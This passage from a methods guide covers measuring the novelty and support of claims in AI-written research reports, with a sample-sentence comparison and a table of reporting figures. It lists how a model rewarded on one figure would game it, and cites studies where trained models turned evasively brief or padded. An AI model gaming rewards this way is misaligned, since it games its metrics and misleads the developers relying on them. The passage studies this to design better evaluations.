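| 3. Screen for copied wording | Seconds on a laptop | Missing paraphrase, and treating a reversed finding as a copy |
| 4. Extract and deduplicate claims | About 200 model calls, plus entailment tests on similar claims | Splitting too finely, or failing to recognise arithmetic |
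| 5. Test support and source dependence | About 11,000 entailment runs with one claim per sentence and ten source sentences per claim | Accepting a claim on partial evidence, so that synthesis looks like restatement |
| 6. Chart gain by section | Almost nothing | Crediting an early summary with the findings of later sections |
| 7. Have people check a sample | The most money and time | Checking too few of the rare cases |

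A sentence that matches a source word for word at step 3 is restatement, so the evaluator can skip the search for pairs of sources for it at step 5. Marking duplicates at step 4 is safer than deleting them, because the evaluator can then restore any true claim that an invented one displaced.

Step 5 need not be slow. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) sped up a claim checker that also searches the web, cutting the time per answer from about two minutes to under five seconds by running its operations in parallel. Their system checked answers to single questions, so a long report would take more time. It also tested only whether evidence supported the claims, without removing sources.

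Zhao and colleagues paid about $28 for each pair of reports an expert compared on eight qualities. Checking whether two named passages support one claim, as in step 7, should cost much less. Restatements, syntheses and unsupported claims should be sampled separately. In a report with 600 claims, 12 of them syntheses, a random sample of 50 would contain only one synthesis on average. Even if people check 50 random claims and find no mistakes, the true error rate could be nearly 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

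The evaluator should test the whole procedure, as well as each measure, on the four planted changes. For example, a heading that step 2 fails to remove may be wrongly treated as a claim at step 4.

### The five sentences, measured side by side

The table uses the earlier settings and the same assumption that visits are a fair measure of demand. The Jaccard column shows each sentence's highest similarity to any earlier sentence, based on three-word shingles.

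| Sentence | Novel words | Density | Closest Jaccard match | Supported claims | New supported claims | Supported syntheses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 (paraphrase) | 14% | 4.43 | None | 1 of 1 | 1 | 0 |
| S2 (verbatim copy) | 0% | 11.00 | 0 | 1 of 1 | 1 | 0 |
| S3 (repetition) | 45% | 0.91 | 0.05 | 1 of 1 | 0 | 0 |
| S4 (synthesis) | 82% | 0.29 | 0 | 3 of 3 | 1 | 1 |
| S5 (unsupported claim) | 67% | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0 of 1 | 0 | 0 |

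No single column classifies all five sentences correctly. The last two columns do not distinguish S3 from S5, and only the support check separates harmless repetition from invention. S1 and S2 differ only in the wording columns. Jaccard similarity rates the invention (S5) as more repetitive than the repetition, because both contain "at the clinic" and S5 is shorter.

A reader can identify each sentence by reading the columns together. S2 has a density equal to its length, S3 has a supported claim that is not new, S4 has the only synthesis, and S5 has no supported claim.

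### Reporting several figures

A short report of results should begin with the source set, the models that extracted and checked the claims, and any assumptions. For the clinic, the source set is Sources A and B, and the assumption is the one about demand. The report should then give the number of claims that people checked, the number of labels they changed, and the figures. The right-hand column shows what a language model would probably learn to do if its developers rewarded only the figure in that row.

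| Figure | Clinic report | Likely result of rewarding it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage and density (lower is better) | 0.56 and 3.3 | Swapping in synonyms, or ignoring the sources |
| Sentences that repeat an earlier one | 1 of 5 | Stopping early, and never reminding readers of the evidence |
| Distinct supported claims | 3 | Listing every fact in the sources, relevant or not |
| Distinct supported claims per 100 words | 4.8 | Stringing together terse facts without explanation |
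| Distinct claims without support | 1 of 4 | Writing little, and copying most of it |
| Supported syntheses | 1 | Mass-producing trivial comparisons |
| Sections with a new supported claim | 3 of 5 | Putting one easy fact in every section |

For the last row, each sentence again counts as a section. In a long report, a chart of the running total would be more informative.

Developers have already seen some of these results in training. At Meta, Chen and colleagues found that rewarding factual precision alone led to shorter, less detailed answers. In an early experiment, they rewarded both precision and detail. When asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", the model replied that he was an immigration attorney and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. The researchers therefore included a check on relevance and general quality in their final reward.

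*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports the same shift toward brief, evasive answers. To counter it, the researchers added a reward for answers that a model judge rated more informative than the original model's. The number of claims hardly increased, possibly because the judge kept choosing the shorter, more accurate answers despite instructions to ignore accuracy.

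Rewarding completeness causes the opposite problem. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to cover as many checklist items as possible in its answers to medical questions. Coverage rose from 22.6% to 35.7%, but the share of sentences that were both necessary and correct fell from 46.6% to 25.5%, and the answers became nearly four times as long. A model judge chose them over the original model's answers only 3.1% of the time. Adding a general rule against repetition, padding and tangents raised the share of necessary and correct sentences only to 27.6%.

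Checking individual sentences worked much better. Ryu and colleagues discard headings and transitions, then give each checklist item one point to divide equally among the sentences that address it. If S1 and S3 both address how waits changed, each gets half a point. A language model sets the number of points a sentence needs to count as necessary. With this method, 53.2% of sentences were necessary and correct, coverage was 32.5%, and the answers were less than half as long as those from the coverage reward. They developed this indirect method because model graders were less reliable when asked directly whether a sentence was necessary. Their chosen grader's answers to that question correlated only moderately with those of a panel of stronger models (0.53), compared with 0.76 for setting the number of points.

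Training needs a single number as the reward, but the way they combined the figures into that number changed what the model learned. A harmonic mean, which stays low if either figure is low, produced the results above. A plain average produced answers with a slightly higher share of necessary and correct content (55.3%) that covered much less of the checklists (26.2%). The separate figures are still worth reporting, because the combined score alone doesn't show which of these trade-offs the model made.
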